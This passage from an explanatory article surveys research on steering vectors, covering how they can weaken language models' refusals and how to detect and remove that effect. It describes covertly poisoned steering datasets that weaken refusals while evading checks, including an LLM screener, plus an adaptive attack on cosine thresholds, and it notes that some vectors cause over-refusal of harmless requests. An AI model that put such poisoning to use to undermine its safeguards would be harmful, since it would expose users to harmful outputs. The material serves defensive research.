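Xiong and colleagues explain the effect by how models begin their answers. A refusal usually starts with words such as "Sorry", and once a model has written a different opening, it tends to continue in a way that matches that opening. Xiong and colleagues compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the early tokens cause the rest of the answer.

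Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of one late layer, about 61% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. Despite these similar shares, the compliance vector reduced Llama 3's refusals much more than the JSON vector did. The plot is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a vector weakens refusals, and they treat it only as an illustration.

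### Predicting the change from the overlap

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested nine behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the behaviours also appear in the corruption study: coordination, myopic reward, survival instinct, and corrigibility (which the corruption study reversed). The vectors were ordinary differences of means from multiple-choice pairs. The researchers varied each vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured harmful compliance, the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

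With direct requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreak prompts, the change exceeded 30 points for some behaviours and ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised harmful compliance, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered it, which would be hard to guess from the dataset's name.

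The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted harmful compliance much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how quickly harmful compliance rose with the steering strength, then compared this rate with the cosine. On direct requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in every model, so vectors that pointed away from refusal raised harmful compliance. In Gemma, the fitted line implies that lowering the cosine by 0.2 adds about 10 percentage points of harmful compliance per unit of α. With one type of jailbreak prompt, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five models but only 2% in the smallest. Each fitted line is based on only nine behaviours.

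Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Their results support this for jailbreak prompts, where the slope of the line was −125 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and −193 in the 32-billion-parameter one. On direct requests, the slopes were nearly the same, at −27 and −29.

Steering vectors that point toward refusal make a model refuse too much. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights did this, sharply increasing the Qwen models' refusals of harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness pointed away from refusal and reduced these refusals. A developer who tested only harmless requests would therefore see the self-awareness vector as an improvement, although it also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

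### Checks that miss the problem

The overlap can also be deliberate. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a covertly altered shared dataset can yield a vector that has its advertised effect but also weakens refusals. This matters because people already share steering data and ready-made vectors online, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, can load a downloaded vector with a single setting.

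A developer can recompute the vector from the published texts and compare it with the vector supplied with them. A match shows that the publisher calculated the vector correctly, but not that the texts are sound, because a faulty dataset produces the same faulty vector each time. Similarly, a digital signature can confirm who published a file but not whether its contents are safe. Comparing the file with an older, trusted copy would be more informative, if the developer has one.

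Testing the advertised trait on harmless prompts also misses the problem. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested eight altered vectors, one in each of two models for each of four traits (writing in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold text). For six of them, the share of responses with the trait was within 7 percentage points of the share with the clean vector. For the other two, it was 8 and 11 points higher, so those two seemed to work better than the clean ones.

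The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen the texts for anything harmful or suspicious. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set, and none of the 128 harmless prompts or 320 unaltered texts. But it flagged only 17 of the 960 altered texts (1.8%), an average of less than one per 40-text dataset. The control results show that the model could recognise openly harmful text, but judging how a set of harmless-looking texts will affect a vector is a different task.

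### Testing refusals directly

Sending harmful requests to the steered model reveals the problem. With the altered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of the 100 harmful requests, compared with less than 11% for seven of the eight clean vectors. Xiong and colleagues recommend running such tests with and without steering before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

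A test of 100 requests is large enough to detect a rise in the true rate from 4% to 20%, because the difference is more than three times its standard error. Smaller effects need many more requests. Reliably detecting a rise from 4% to 7% would take about 900 requests in each condition, or somewhat fewer if both conditions use the same ones.

Li and colleagues found much larger changes with jailbreak prompts than with direct requests, so a test that uses only direct requests can underestimate the loss of refusals. The developer should also include harmless requests, to detect a vector that makes the model refuse everything. Classifiers differ widely in what they count as a refusal, so the developer has to use the same one for the steered and unsteered responses, and someone should read a sample of them.

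As with other side effects, a failed test does not show that anyone tampered with the data. The cause does not affect whether the vector should be used.

### Removing the overlap by projection

A developer who knows the refusal direction can remove it from the steering vector in the same way as a known topic direction:

```
v_safe = v − (v · r) r
```

The vector r must have length 1. For v = (4, −3) and r = (0, 1), the dot product is −3, and the result is (4, 0). This new vector is perpendicular to r, so adding it no longer changes the refusal component at that layer. The formula gives the same result if r points the opposite way, toward complying.

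Removing the refusal direction r from a steering vector v leaves √(1 − cos²) of v's original length, where cos is the cosine similarity between v and r. At a cosine of 0.5, v keeps 87% of its length, and at 0.1 it keeps more than 99%. A vector that overlaps substantially with refusal can therefore lose little of its length when the overlap is removed.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied this projection to their eight altered vectors. On average, it closed 82% of the gap in harmful compliance between the altered vector and the clean one. For example, if the altered vector led to 50% harmful compliance and the clean one to 5%, closing 82% of the gap would lower the rate to about 13%. The share of harmless responses with the advertised trait changed by at most 0.09. The trait survived because the clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines between -0.10 and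 0.10, so the projection removed almost none of the trait.

Applying the projection to the clean vectors did little harm. For the seven that steered well, the share of responses with the trait changed by at most 0.02. A developer could therefore project every downloaded vector without first deciding whether to trust it. The exception is a vector meant to change refusals, such as the compliance vector, because projection would remove much of its intended effect along with the side effect.

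### Why projection helps less with ordinary datasets

Projection was much less effective on the unaltered behaviour vectors that Li and colleagues studied. It reduced the average change in harmful compliance by about 15% to 25% in five of the six models, and by 11% in the smallest. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector perpendicular to one of them can still affect the others. They also suggest that later layers can turn some other part of the vector back into a component that weakens refusal.

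Other research supports the idea that refusal involves several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more like one another than like refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has not specified clearly. The categories also shared a core, which may be why adding a single direction is enough to cause refusals, while removing one leaves part of the mechanism intact.

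In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two members of Li's team (Li and Kasneci, 2026) then looked for a better direction to remove from the steering vector. They start with an arbitrary direction and adjust it by training. They want the model, steered with the direction removed, to be at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. Responses that show the trait must also stay close to those of the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. If the search breaks either constraint, the method automatically gives that constraint more weight.

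They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives average harmful compliance over a range of attacks.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
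| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase caused by steering. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. This is good evidence that much of the side effect can be separated from the trait, even where the standard direction does not capture it. However, the learned direction requires a separate training run for each vector, with a set of harmful requests to train on. The results also cover only three behaviours, which the researchers chose because steering works well on them.

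Projection probably worked better on the altered datasets (82%) because Aidakhmetov and colleagues used the same estimate of the refusal direction to create the problem and to repair it, so most of the harm lay along the direction that the projection removed. A developer would have to estimate the direction independently and might remove less of the harm, so they should repeat the refusal test after projecting.

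### Adding harmful requests to the dataset

Another option is to change the dataset. In a small trial on Llama 3, Xiong and colleagues combined 50 harmless instructions that the model should follow with 50 harmful ones that it should refuse. Harmful answers to direct requests fell to 5%, compared with 36% for the compliance vector and 4% for the unsteered model in the same trial.

The trial does not show that the mixed vector is still useful. Llama 3 refused only 2% of harmless requests without steering and 1% with the mixed vector, a difference that could be due to chance. A vector with almost no effect would give nearly the same results on both tests. Gemma refused 18% of harmless requests, so it would have been a better model for testing whether the mixed vector still reduces these refusals.

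### Rejecting vectors that overlap too much

A developer can reject, rather than repair, any vector whose cosine similarity to the direction that suppresses refusal exceeds a threshold. Once that direction is known, checking a vector takes one calculation. The altered vectors had similarities of 0.22 to 0.59 and the clean ones at most 0.10, so a threshold between 0.10 and 0.22 would have separated the two groups.

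An attacker who knew about the threshold would try to stay below it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested such an attack for one trait, lowercase writing, in Llama 3.1. With no threshold, the altered vector led to a harmful compliance rate of 55%. When the cosine could not exceed 0.10, the rate was 5.7%, close to the clean vector's 4.3%. Across this and four other thresholds up to 0.30, the attack never kept more than 9% of its original effect.

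This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from three runs per threshold on one trait in one model. At the loosest threshold, 0.30, the vectors reached a cosine of only 0.21, so the experiment does not show how much harm a vector with a cosine of 0.30 would do. The right threshold may also differ between models, because the slopes Li and colleagues measured with jailbreak prompts suggest that the same overlap does several times as much damage in some models as in others.

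A threshold would also reject some ordinary behaviour vectors that nobody has altered, such as the self-awareness vector. That vector does weaken refusals, so rejecting it is not really a false alarm.

Projection and the threshold can protect a direction only if the developer already knows it. Arditi and colleagues' method makes the refusal direction easy to estimate, but a developer worried about another behaviour would first have to find its direction. The tests on altered data used only two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, and datasets of 20 pairs. Nobody has shown that the results hold for much larger models or for datasets with hundreds of pairs.

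### When most of the examples are altered

Robust mean estimators are unlikely to help if an attacker has slightly changed most of the examples. The estimators that Anderson and colleagues tested need a majority of clean examples to estimate where the centre should be.

Suppose an alteration shifts every positive activation by (0, −1). The distances between the activations stay the same, and whichever points the estimator discards, the average of the rest is still shifted by (0, −1). Checking whether the pairs agree with one another also fails, because they all contain the same error. This is a geometric argument, and nobody has tested the estimators on such data.

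Comparing the vector with something outside the dataset, such as the refusal direction or a vector computed from pairs that the developer wrote, can reveal the shift. For a simple trait, writing new pairs may be easier than checking somebody else's. In Braun's experiments, 100 pairs were usually enough to determine a vector's direction closely. The developer would still have to test the new vector on harmful requests, because the JSON dataset weakened refusals even though nobody had altered it.
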